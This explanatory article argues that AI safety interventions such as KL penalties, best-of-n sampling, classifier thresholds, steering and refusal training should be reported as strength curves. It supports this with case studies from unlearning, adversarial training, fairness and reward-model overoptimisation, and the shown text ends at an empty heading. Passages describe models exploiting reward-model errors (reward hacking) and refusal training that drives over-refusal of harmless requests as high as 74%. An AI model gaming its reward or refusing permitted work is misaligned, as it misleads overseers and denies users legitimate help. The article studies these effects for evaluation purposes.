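# Reporting safety interventions as strength curves rather than single operating points

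## What is a strength setting, and what does reporting only one leave out?

A safety intervention is a change that developers make so that an AI model does less harm. It can be extra training, a filter in front of the model, a rule for choosing among the model's answers, or an edit to its internal computation. Most interventions have an adjustable number, called the strength parameter, that sets how strongly they act. For example, a filter may block every request with a danger score above 0.3 or only those above 0.9, and a training run may make one pass over its data or four. Greater strength usually increases both the intended effect, such as fewer answers to dangerous requests, and unwanted effects, such as refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal).

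A method with a strength parameter is a family of systems, one for each value of the parameter, and a study that reports results at a single value describes only one member of that family. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reflects this in its notation by defining a method as a set of answer distributions indexed by a parameter θ. Judging a whole family by one member can mislead, especially when ranking two families by one member of each.

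### Five adjustable interventions

Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would. A **KL penalty** keeps the model close to its starting point, the reference policy, while this goes on. The training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference policy. KL stands for the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the model's output distribution has moved, and λ is the penalty weight. The formula is standard; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it along with the usual estimate for a single token, λ times the gap between the two models' log-probabilities. A higher λ makes it costlier to favour answers that were unlikely under the reference policy. That limits how far the model can exploit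 mistakes in the reward model, and it also gives up some of the improvement that the training was for. Zero is a possible value too: *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs that succeeded without any explicit penalty.

**Best-of-n** sampling does not change the model's weights. The system draws n answers to each prompt and delivers the one that the reward model scores highest, so n = 1 is the unmodified model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the resulting KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.6 nats at n = 4 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. A large n takes more computation and, because the reward model is imperfect, also selects for its errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove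 that a well-chosen n can be optimal under strong assumptions about the base model, and that a large n leads to reward hacking, where answers get high scores without the quality those scores should indicate.

A safety classifier scores each request or answer, and the **classifier threshold** determines which scores lead to a block. Whether a higher threshold makes the filter stricter is a matter of convention, so "threshold 0.7" on its own could mean a strict filter or a lax one. In *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which tests a detector for models that take both images and text, a lower threshold catches more unsafe requests but also rejects more harmless ones. In *VLMShield* (2026), a higher threshold has this effect: at 0.3 to 0.4, the detector accepts at least 99% of harmless prompts and 5% to 10% of attacks succeed, while at 0.6 to 0.7, no attack succeeds but the detector accepts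 only 84% to 90% of harmless prompts.

Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it writes. Researchers compute the average difference between the model's activations on examples that show a behaviour and examples that show its opposite. They multiply this difference by a **steering coefficient** α and add the result to the activations at one layer, as Raj (2026) does in *How Far Can You Steer?*. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative α pushes it the other way. A larger coefficient generally produces more of the target behaviour and more side effects, such as lost fluency or accuracy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that the two rose together for most of the adjustable methods they tested, although some weak interventions improved measures they were not aimed at.

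Finally, developers can vary the **amount of refusal training**: how many examples of refused requests the model sees, what share of the training data they make up, or how many passes training makes over the data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training the model Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. By the fourth pass, unsafe responses on a broader set of tests had fallen from 26% to 0.1%, while over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, had risen from 2% to 74%. Reporting either change alone would give a badly wrong picture of the model.

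### Points, curves and frontiers

An operating point is one value of the strength parameter, with the benefit and side effects measured at that value. A strength curve plots benefit against side effects for many values of the parameter.

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The points that no other available point dominates form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) credits the idea to his *Cours d'économie politique* (1896–97). Similarly, one method dominates another if its curve is at least as good at every level of side effects and better at some.

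Some settings on a method's strength curve may not be on the frontier, because another setting of the same method dominates them. *DataRx* (2026) mixes safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning data and varies their share. When the examples came from one dataset, BeaverTails, the model became less safe as the share increased. Unless over-refusal also fell, the smaller shares dominate the larger ones, and there is no reason to choose the larger ones.

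A matched comparison adjusts each method until its side effects are equally large, then compares the benefits. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) does this for monitors, which are classifiers that detect harmful requests to a model, by setting each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of the same 10,000 harmless messages. The match holds only for those messages. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from a second collection of chats.

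### An invented comparison of two methods

The numbers in this example are made up. Methods A and B both reduce the share of harmful requests that a model answers, but both also cause some over-refusal. Lower is better on both measures. Sweeping each method's strength parameter gives four operating points per method.

| Over-refusal | Harmful requests answered, method A | Harmful requests answered, method B |
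|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 22% |
| 3% | 15% | 16% |
| 8% | 8% | 12% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose a paper compares A at 8% over-refusal, where it answers 8% of harmful requests, with B at its mildest setting of 1% over-refusal, where it answers 22%. The paper's headline result is a 14-percentage-point lead for A, calculated from correct numbers.

Most of A's 14-point lead comes from the difference in settings. Turning B up from 1% to 8% over-refusal would by itself have cut its answered share from 22% to 12%, which accounts for 10 of the 14 points. The remaining 4 points are the difference between the methods at 8% over-refusal. At 1% over-refusal, B leads by 8 points. With straight lines between the measured points, the curves cross at about 2.8% over-refusal, so B is the better choice for a developer who can tolerate less than that and A for one who can tolerate more. The best frontier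 available from the two methods takes its first point from B and its other three from A.

If the paper printed both measures for both methods, a careful reader could have been suspicious of the headline. A's point has fewer harmful answers but more over-refusal than B's, so neither point dominates the other. The reader still couldn't tell which method is better, because the two points are equally compatible with A being better everywhere, B being better everywhere, and the curves crossing. Even if one method's point dominated the other's at one setting, that wouldn't show which method is better at other settings. For example, A's point dominates B's at 3% over-refusal, but B is ahead at 1%.

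A real comparison on the same two axes went through several of these stages. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) put Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, in front of a small language model and tested two arrangements on 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The single gate blocks any prompt that Jev scores at 0.5 or more. The tiered filter blocks prompts at 0.9 or more and passes those below 0.3. For scores in between, the language model writes an answer and Jev checks it. At these settings, the gate refused 10.8% of harmless prompts and answered 2.4% of harmful ones, while the tiered filter refused 4.0% and answered 5.6%, so either could be advertised as the better one.

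Cognetti and Krishnamachari then raised the gate's threshold to 0.765, where it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, as the tiered filter did. The gate now answered 4.6% of harmful prompts, fewer than the tiered filter as first configured. Retuning the tiered filter's three thresholds lowered its figure to 3.9% at the same over-refusal, a lead of about five prompts out of 720. That lead disappeared on fresh prompts. With thresholds chosen on 60% of the data under a 10% cap on over-refusal, both arrangements answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts in the remainder and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones, and the tiered filter's selected thresholds left its second check unused. The two arrangements therefore seem close to tied, which none of the single-setting comparisons would have revealed. The outcome measure is also rough, because it counts any answer that is not a refusal. In a sample of 40 such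 answers from the unfiltered model to harmful prompts, a human reader judged 34 to be harmful.

### Moving along a curve and shifting it

When researchers report that an intervention made a model safer, the intervention may have moved the model along a curve that was already available, trading some helpfulness for some safety. Or it may have shifted the curve, so that the model is safer at the same level of helpfulness. Only a shift gives developers a result they could not already get by adjusting an existing setting.

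Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perceptual judgements, offers one way to separate them. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. With z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discriminability, d′, measures how well refusals separate unsafe from safe requests. The criterion, c, measures bias against refusing, so a lower c means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. Changing c with d′ fixed moves the model along one curve, whereas raising d′ moves it to a better curve.

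Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. They ran 13 models on fixed sets of requests under eight families of safety instruction, each written at three levels of clarity. As the instructions went from vague to explicit to explicit with a default action for doubtful cases, the mean criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36. Mean d′ did not change significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). By the formulas, lowering the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36 with d′ held at 2.36 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 79%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4.6% to 6.2%. A study that reported only the refusals of unsafe requests would present the clearer prompt as a safety gain, when the model had only become more likely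 to refuse requests of both kinds. d′ did differ widely between models.

The curves in this analysis come from a formula that assumes the evidence for "safe" and "unsafe" follows two normal distributions of equal spread. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that the curves are not measured threshold sweeps. Some settings also change d′. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, changes only the criterion on factual questions, and found that it also changed sensitivity.

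Training can also move a model along a line that trades safety against helpfulness. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open-weight models as tool-using agents for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other in both orders, and for both at once. Across all of these, gains in one went with losses in the other along a single linear trend (R² = 0.77). Training on both at once produced another point on that trend. The trend describes this training procedure on these models, not such tasks in general, since GPT-5.1, which Plaut did not train, scored well on both. The combined runs also had far fewer usable training examples, which may be part of why they did not improve on the trend.

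When Gao and colleagues varied λ, the strength of the KL penalty, the quality of the answers depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. They measured quality with a separate reward model that stood in for human judgement. Raising the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

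Papers often claim to have shifted a curve, which is harder to establish. *BSO* (2026) presents a training objective that improves both safety and helpfulness on both models tested, with results beyond a frontier drawn through four rival methods. A frontier drawn through a single point from each method can't show whether the new objective also beats everything the rivals could reach at other strengths. The new objective has its own strength setting, a penalty on unsafe responses. Setting it too low penalises those responses too little, and setting it too high reduces the helpfulness score, so the size of any shift also depends on this setting.

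### Three ways to report

The most complete way to report a method is to publish its whole curve. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends plotting each method's parameter sweep and comparing the Pareto fronts, which guards against the accusation that researchers picked a flattering setting and lets readers apply their own constraints. Curves can also show that two methods perform about equally well. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty for a new training algorithm and an established one and got nearly the same relation between reward and KL divergence from both. The compute needed for a curve varies enormously with the kind of setting. Researchers can store a classifier's scores once and recompute the results at every threshold, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did, but if the setting is the amount of training, each point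 requires another training run. Plaut's experiments took about 400 GPU-days for one benchmark.

A matched comparison is easier to read and often takes less work to run, since it gives one benefit figure per method at the same level of side effects. However, the result can depend on the level chosen. In the invented example, B wins when the methods are matched at 1% over-refusal, but A wins at 8%. Raj reduces this problem by using three limits, allowing a steered model to lose 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy on standard tests. Under each limit, he selects the coefficient with the largest effect on behaviour, then keeps it fixed when testing on new data.

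The third practice is to report only the setting that is, or will be, in use. Yang and colleagues describe one example, FaithSteer-BENCH, a benchmark that tests the reliability of each steering method at a single calibrated coefficient. Someone who must run method A at 8% over-refusal and wants to know how many harmful requests will get through does not need the other three rows of the table.

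## When has comparing methods at one setting given the wrong answer?

Comparing methods at a single setting has produced wrong rankings in machine unlearning, in training image classifiers to resist attacks, and in algorithmic fairness. In each field, researchers later reran known methods with matched or better-chosen settings and got a different ranking.

The earlier comparisons contained three kinds of error. The first is unequal strength, where one method is applied more strongly than its rival and so has both more benefit and larger side effects. The second is unequal tuning effort, which leaves training settings that suit one method better than the other. The third is unequal base models, where the methods start from models of different quality and the starting model's existing abilities are credited to the intervention. Plotting strength curves reveals unequal strength, but it does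 not correct for poor tuning or a weak base model, either of which produces a worse curve.

### Unequal tuning in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing chosen knowledge, such as private facts about a person or hazardous biology, from a trained model without damaging its other knowledge. Researchers then test the model on the knowledge it should have lost (the forget set) and on knowledge it should still have (the retain set).

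*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares two unlearning methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images and text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set material towards a random vector and keeps its activations on other material close to their original values. KL Min makes the correct answers to forget-set questions less likely and uses a KL penalty to keep the model's other answers close to those of the reference policy.

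In each comparison, RMU and KL Min were trained at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model's weights. They were scored on held-out examples by average performance on the retain set minus average performance on the forget set. At 10⁻⁵, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL Min won by a wide margin. A benchmark that used either rate for every method would have found a clear winner, but the winner would have depended on the rate.

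A learning rate is only partly a strength parameter. Larger steps usually carry a model further from its starting point, which increases both forgetting and damage. But the same rate can be mild for one training objective and damaging for another, and a rate that is too low may have no effect. Chew and colleagues saw this with IDK, which trains the model to answer that it doesn't know. On questions about pictures of fruit, three of the four rates they tried left forget-set accuracy almost unchanged after eight passes over the data, and only the highest worked. The reversal between RMU and KL Min is therefore evidence that the two methods need separate tuning, but it doesn't establish that their strength curves cross.

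To fix this, they built a new benchmark, GEMMU, and tuned each method separately. GEMMU covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models learned about in pre-training. For eight of the nine methods, they tried four learning rates, and for three of those eight they also tried three values of a second setting. For the ninth method, MANU, which removes neurons, they tried four pruning ratios. They then ran the held-out test on each method's best configuration, as scored on the training questions.

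The table gives the resulting ranks, with scores calculated from the published averages. Before unlearning, the score is −3.8 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and −1.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Method | How it works | Rank (score), LLaVA | Rank (score), Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADiff | Makes forget-set answers less likely, trains normally on the retain set | 1 (60.9) | 2 (53.6) |
| IDK | Trains the model to say it doesn't know | 2 (34.4) | 3 (31.4) |
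| KL Min | Makes forget-set answers less likely, with a KL penalty | 3 (34.0) | 7 (0.6) |
| SCRUB | Moves away from a frozen copy of the model on the forget set, towards it on the retain set | 4 (31.1) | 1 (59.0) |
| RMU | Scrambles activations on the forget set | 5 (17.9) | 4 (31.3) |
| MANU | Removes neurons that matter most for the forget set | 6 (4.2) | 5 (21.6) |
| LLMU | Like KL Min, and also trains on unrelated answers | 7 (1.6) | 6 (1.2) |
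| GA | Only makes forget-set answers less likely | 8 (0.0) | 8 (−0.6) |
| NPO | A gentler form of GA | 9 (−0.1) | 9 (−1.2) |

Even with separate tuning, KL Min came third on one model and seventh on the other, where it barely changed anything. The search range probably ended too low for it. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the search selected the highest rate available for KL Min, 2 × 10⁻⁵, whereas on LLaVA it selected 5 × 10⁻⁵. It selected the top of the range for six of the eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B and five on LLaVA, so several methods might do better with a wider search. The search did not include KL Min's penalty weight λ, which is more plainly a strength parameter. All of these results come from one random seed.

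MANU had beaten GADiff on an earlier benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, but lost to it on GEMMU with both models. The difference between the benchmarks may explain this reversal better than how the methods were tuned. MLLMU-Bench used invented people whom the models had learned about through fine-tuning, while GEMMU tests real knowledge from pre-training, which is harder to remove.

The GEMMU ranking still uses one operating point per method, chosen by a score that gives forgetting and retention equal weight. GADiff leads on LLaVA because it erased nearly all of the forget set. Its accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about retained knowledge fell from 72% to 48%, while SCRUB's fell only to 70%. A developer who couldn't accept GADiff's loss would need a different ranking. Chew and colleagues plotted forgetting against lost retention for every configuration on LLaVA, and many configurations damaged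 retained knowledge about as much as the knowledge they were meant to remove. But they advise future benchmarks only to tune each method, not to report curves.

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) ran a much larger search on image classifiers, comparing 18 unlearning methods on five datasets and two architectures, with 300 configurations searched for each method. Continuing to train on the retained data, an old method that newer work often treats as a weak baseline, was reliable with good settings. Gradient ascent (GA in the table), another old baseline, did badly even after the search.

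Comparing methods across many settings can still mislead if some are tuned more carefully than others. In *Unilogit*, Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025) plotted a new unlearning method against its rivals at many settings. On RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people, they swept the learning rate for their own method and its closest rival but took the other methods' settings from the original papers. Their method had the best curve, but plain gradient ascent was close behind and might have come closer with the same search.

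### Unequal strength in machine unlearning

GEMMU's score requires a choice about how much lost retention a given amount of forgetting is worth. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided that choice in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* by first making retention roughly equal. They tested unlearning methods on Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, two language models fine-tuned on the biographies of invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. The task for each method was to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

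Their measure of remaining knowledge is extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete correctly by itself after seeing the shortest sufficient opening. If a model needs the first 5 words of a 20-word answer to produce the rest, its extraction strength is about 0.75. The value should stay high on retained data and fall on the data to be forgotten. The comparison then goes as follows:

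1. Measure the original model's extraction strength on retained data.
2. Run the unlearning method to get new weights θ.
3. Blend them with the original weights θ_ref, using a factor α between 0 and 1: θ_mix = (1 − α) θ_ref + α θ. At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 the fully unlearned one.
4. Find the largest α at which the blend keeps a set share of the original extraction strength on retained data (95% for Phi-1.5, 90% for Llama-2-7B). Retention falls fairly steadily as α rises, so a binary search finds it quickly: try 0.5, then 0.75 if retention was high enough or 0.25 if it wasn't, and so on.
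5. Compare the blends by their extraction strength on the forget set, where lower is better.

The factor α is a strength parameter added after training. The procedure compares methods at the same loss of retention, which changed their ranking considerably. For Llama-2-7B with 5% of the data to forget, the original model scored 0.83 on retained data and 0.77 on the forget set.

| Method | Retained, before blending | Forget set, before blending | Retained, after blending | Forget set, after blending |
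|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| KL Min | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Before blending, NPO scored worst of the four methods on forgetting, and the other three scored perfectly. But GA and RMU had also erased the knowledge they were supposed to retain. Once blending had restored retention, GA had removed almost none of the knowledge it was meant to remove, and NPO was close to the best.

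The match is approximate. The target was 90% of the original retention, but GA's blend kept 94% and RMU's kept 86%, which somewhat disadvantages GA in the comparison. Wang and colleagues also tried other targets in the 5% setups, and the ranking on the original questions stayed the same.

Before blending, GA forgot more than NPO but retained less in all six combinations of model and forget-set size. At matched retention, GA still forgot more in three of the six on the original questions, and NPO forgot more in the other three. On paraphrased questions, which test whether forgetting carries over to new wording, NPO forgot more in five.

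Matching retention does not make up for poor tuning either. GADiff has a weight that sets how much the retain set counts in training. In the same Llama-2-7B setup, after blending, its extraction strength on the forget set was 0.34 at a weight of 2, 0.09 at 4 and 0.74 at 100. Wang and colleagues recommend 2 for general use. With each method at its recommended weight, KL Min leads in this setup, followed by NPO and then GADiff. With each at the best weight from its sweep, NPO has the lowest extraction strength at 0.04, followed by GADiff at 0.09 and KL Min at 0.10. Picking the best weight after seeing the results makes all three methods look better than they should, but the ranking clearly depends on which weights are used.

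Another way to match retention is to retune each method, but Wang and colleagues prefer blending because results vary erratically with training settings and each retuning requires another training run. But blending an overtrained model with the original doesn't produce the same model as training for less time. When they stopped KL Min's training early and then blended, its extraction strength on the forget set fell from 0.10 to 0.02 in this setup, and it retained more. GA, which overshoots badly, might also look better with less training.

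Some contests between unlearning methods turn out to be comparisons between points on one curve. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, consider the objective

w · L_retain − (1 − w) · L_forget

where each L is the model's prediction error on that set, training minimises the whole expression, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. GA is the case w = 0. GADiff is w = 0.5, and ordinary training on the retain set is w = 1. A paper that reports GADiff beating GA has therefore compared two strengths of one method. Bu and colleagues swept w and plotted the resulting curve. They prove that every w strictly between 0 and 1 gives a point on the Pareto frontier, provided training finds the best possible solution, which it may not. They also point out that a frontier point can be useless, since a model that remembers everything perfectly is on the frontier as well.

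### Early stopping in adversarial training

Image classifiers can fail when an attacker changes each pixel too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training reduces these failures by training the classifier on attacked images. The plain version dates from 2017, and many later papers claimed to improve on it. One of the best known, TRADES (2019), adds a term to the training loss that balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on attacked ones.

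Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the amount of training accounted for most of the apparent progress. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the plain method's error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end. TRADES had reported 43.4%, which looked like a large gain over the plain method, but its published code stopped training early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They also stopped the plain method at its best point, using the TRADES paper's architecture and attack, and got an error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the reported TRADES figure.

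They chose that stopping point by looking at test results, which makes the method look better than it is. A check with a smaller network suggests that this mattered little. Choosing the stopping point on 1,000 held-out images gave 46.9% error, compared with 46.7% at the best point on the test set. One of the additions they tested, unlabelled training images, did clearly improve on early stopping alone. Combined with early stopping, it reduced the smaller network's error to 40.2%.

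This comparison was also flawed. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noticed that TRADES and the early-stopped baseline used different weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's weights towards zero during training. While generating the attacked images, they also ran batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, in different modes ("train" in one and "eval" in the other). Pang and colleagues trained both methods under several combinations of these settings, using the best checkpoint each time. These are their results for one architecture, with accuracy on attacked images measured by AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks.

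| Settings | Plain: attacked | Plain: clean | TRADES: attacked | TRADES: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each method's own published settings | 52.2% | 86.1% | 51.5% | 85.2% |
| Both at weight decay 0.0002, train mode | 48.7% | 86.1% | 50.9% | 84.5% |
| Both at weight decay 0.0005, train mode | 52.2% | 86.1% | 53.8% | 84.0% |
| Both at weight decay 0.0005, eval mode | 51.9% | 87.4% | 53.8% | 85.5% |

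When each method uses its own settings, the plain method does slightly better than TRADES on both clean and attacked images. When the settings are matched, TRADES does better on attacked images by 1.6 to 2.2 points but worse on clean images by 1.6 to 2.0 points. So early stopping removed most of the reported gain, and the difference in settings hid the rest.

The remaining difference could also be a difference in strength. Neither method dominates the other at matched settings, and these results do not vary the adjustable weight on TRADES's balancing term. TRADES may have a better curve, or it may only be at a different point on a similar one.

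### Unequal base models in algorithmic fairness

A model that predicts, say, whether a person has health insurance usually makes more errors for some racial groups than for others. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a simple correction called postprocessing, which keeps the model's scores but sets a separate decision threshold for each group so that true and false positive rates are equal across groups. Hundreds of later papers claimed to do better by altering the training data or the training algorithm.

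Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, used 11,000 trained models to test claims that newer fairness methods outperform postprocessing. They identified two errors in earlier comparisons. First, researchers compared methods at different strengths. They usually used postprocessing to equalise error rates exactly, while the newer methods only brought them closer together, which reduces accuracy less. Second, the comparisons used different base models, so a new method might have been more accurate because its base model was better, regardless of how it achieved fairness.

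To correct the difference in strength, Cruz and Hardt worked out how to postprocess to any chosen level of unfairness. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in either error rate, and required it to stay below a limit r:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | group a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group b, Y = y)| ≤ r, for every pair of groups and for y = 0 and 1

Here Y is the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction. At r = 0 the error rates must be exactly equal. A larger r allows more unfairness and usually more accuracy, so r works as a strength parameter. One trained model yields a curve without retraining.

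To account for the difference in base models, they introduced unprocessing, roughly postprocessing in reverse. Suppose model A is accurate but unfair, and model B, trained with a fairness method, is fairer but less accurate. Unprocessing takes B's scores and resets the group thresholds to maximise accuracy with no fairness limit. This gives an unconstrained model, B*, that one can compare directly with A. If A is more accurate than B*, then A has the better scores, and postprocessing A down to B's level of unfairness should give a model at least as accurate as B.

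The main experiments used five prediction tasks from US census survey data, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people in each. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models: 20 combinations of standard learners and fairness methods, with 50 random configurations of each. They unprocessed all 1,000, picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, and postprocessed it to every level of unfairness in steps of 0.01. On all five tasks, the resulting curve matched or beat every other model, within the margin of error.

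On three of the five tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Those methods had produced better scores, possibly because some of them use far more computation. One took about ten times as long to train as the standard learner it was built on. The result favours using thresholds to trade accuracy for fairness, though fairness methods may sometimes produce a better model to apply them to.

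All six datasets in the study are tables of personal attributes, so the result may not extend to other kinds of data. Hardt, Price and Srebro had proved that postprocessing is close to optimal when the model's scores are close to the best possible predictions under squared error. Cruz and Hardt think standard learners probably meet this condition on tables, but they did not test images or text. Other researchers have constructed cases where postprocessing is far from optimal. The comparison also covers only five fairness methods, all with usable public code, and only one definition of fairness.

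### How common single-setting comparisons are

Chew and colleagues checked how training settings were chosen in eight earlier benchmarks for unlearning in image-and-text models. If a paper didn't describe this, they looked at its released code.

| Choice of training settings | Number | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One shared configuration for all methods | 5 | MMUBench, MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR, UMU-Bench, OFFSIDE |
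| Separate settings for each method | 2 | FIUBench, PEBench |
| Not stated | 1 | PULSE |

Adversarial training methods have been compared using inconsistent training settings. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 methods on CIFAR-10 and found three different values of weight decay and training lengths from 30 to 300 passes over the data. Only two of the 21 methods stopped training early. Changing the weight decay alone shifted the accuracy of plain adversarial training under one attack by about 7 points, more than many of the claimed improvements.

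Neither count covers papers on refusal training, steering or reward models, so neither shows what share of alignment papers report a single setting. The reversals don't show how often single-setting comparisons are wrong either, because these researchers looked where they suspected weak comparisons. Of the three fields, only unlearning deals with language models, and even there the order of GA and NPO depended on the model and the amount of data to forget. Among other alignment methods, a ranking reversed in one steering benchmark but held at every data size in one study of safety training.

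## What happens to true quality as a model is optimised harder against a reward model?

Optimising a language model harder against a reward model usually improves its answers at first and then makes them worse, even while the reward model's scores keep rising. A stricter filter or more refusal training generally adds safety but has growing side effects. With a reward model, the benefit itself peaks, so optimisation can go too far even for a developer who doesn't mind side effects.

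The proxy reward is the imperfect score that training or selection optimises. The gold reward is a score that represents what developers really want. Overoptimisation is the range of optimisation strengths over which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls.

### A simulated judge

Researchers had often noticed overoptimisation before 2022, but tracing a curve requires measurements at many strengths, and human ratings were too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n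 sampling and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

Gold scores on single questions change erratically as n increases, but averages over many questions form smooth curves. One question in the best-of-n runs with a 12-million-parameter proxy was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the answer selected was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55.

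Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each method. With d the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, average gold reward is

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficients α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting model.

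Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results accurately.

### Where the peak is

Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n,

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β

For reinforcement learning,

α − β − β log d = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd

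Past the peak, the best-of-n formula falls faster than the reinforcement learning formula. At twice the peak distance, its gain is zero, while the reinforcement learning formula still gives 61% of its maximum.

Suppose, for illustration, that a best-of-n system has α = 1 and β = 0.25. Solving KL = log n − (n − 1)/n for n gives the following settings.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | n | Gold reward |
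|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

If a paper reports a gold reward of 0.75 at a single value of n, readers can't tell from that score whether n is too low, leaving room for improvement, or too high, wasting thousands of samples per prompt. A developer should raise n in the first case and lower it in the second. The proxy reward doesn't help to tell them apart, because it keeps rising as n increases.

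In the same example, reporting one setting is less of a problem if the developer already knows roughly where the peak is. The curve is flat near the peak, and any n from about 25 to 1,400 gives at least 94% of the maximum, so the exact choice of n hardly matters.

Improving the reward model changes the curve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so with larger proxies true quality peaked higher and after more optimisation. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the optimised model had less effect on where the peak fell. A 6-billion-parameter model started at a higher quality than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

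Another way to change the curve is to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. If a developer does this k times, and the coefficients stay the same each time, Gao and colleagues calculate that

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak of this formula is k times as far out and k times as high as it would be without retraining. The paper did not test this prediction, which can hold only up to some value of k, because otherwise frequent retraining would give unlimited gains.

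### The KL penalty as early stopping

In runs with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and a proxy reward model of the same size, raising the KL penalty weight λ acted like early stopping. The higher penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence on the same gold-reward curve.

At any given KL divergence, penalised runs had higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones but no measurable gain in gold reward. Researchers who measured only proxy reward would have concluded that the penalty shifted the curve.

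The result may not carry over to other setups, because Gao and colleagues left most training settings at their defaults. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much the model changes at each step. This built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

### Why gold reward falls

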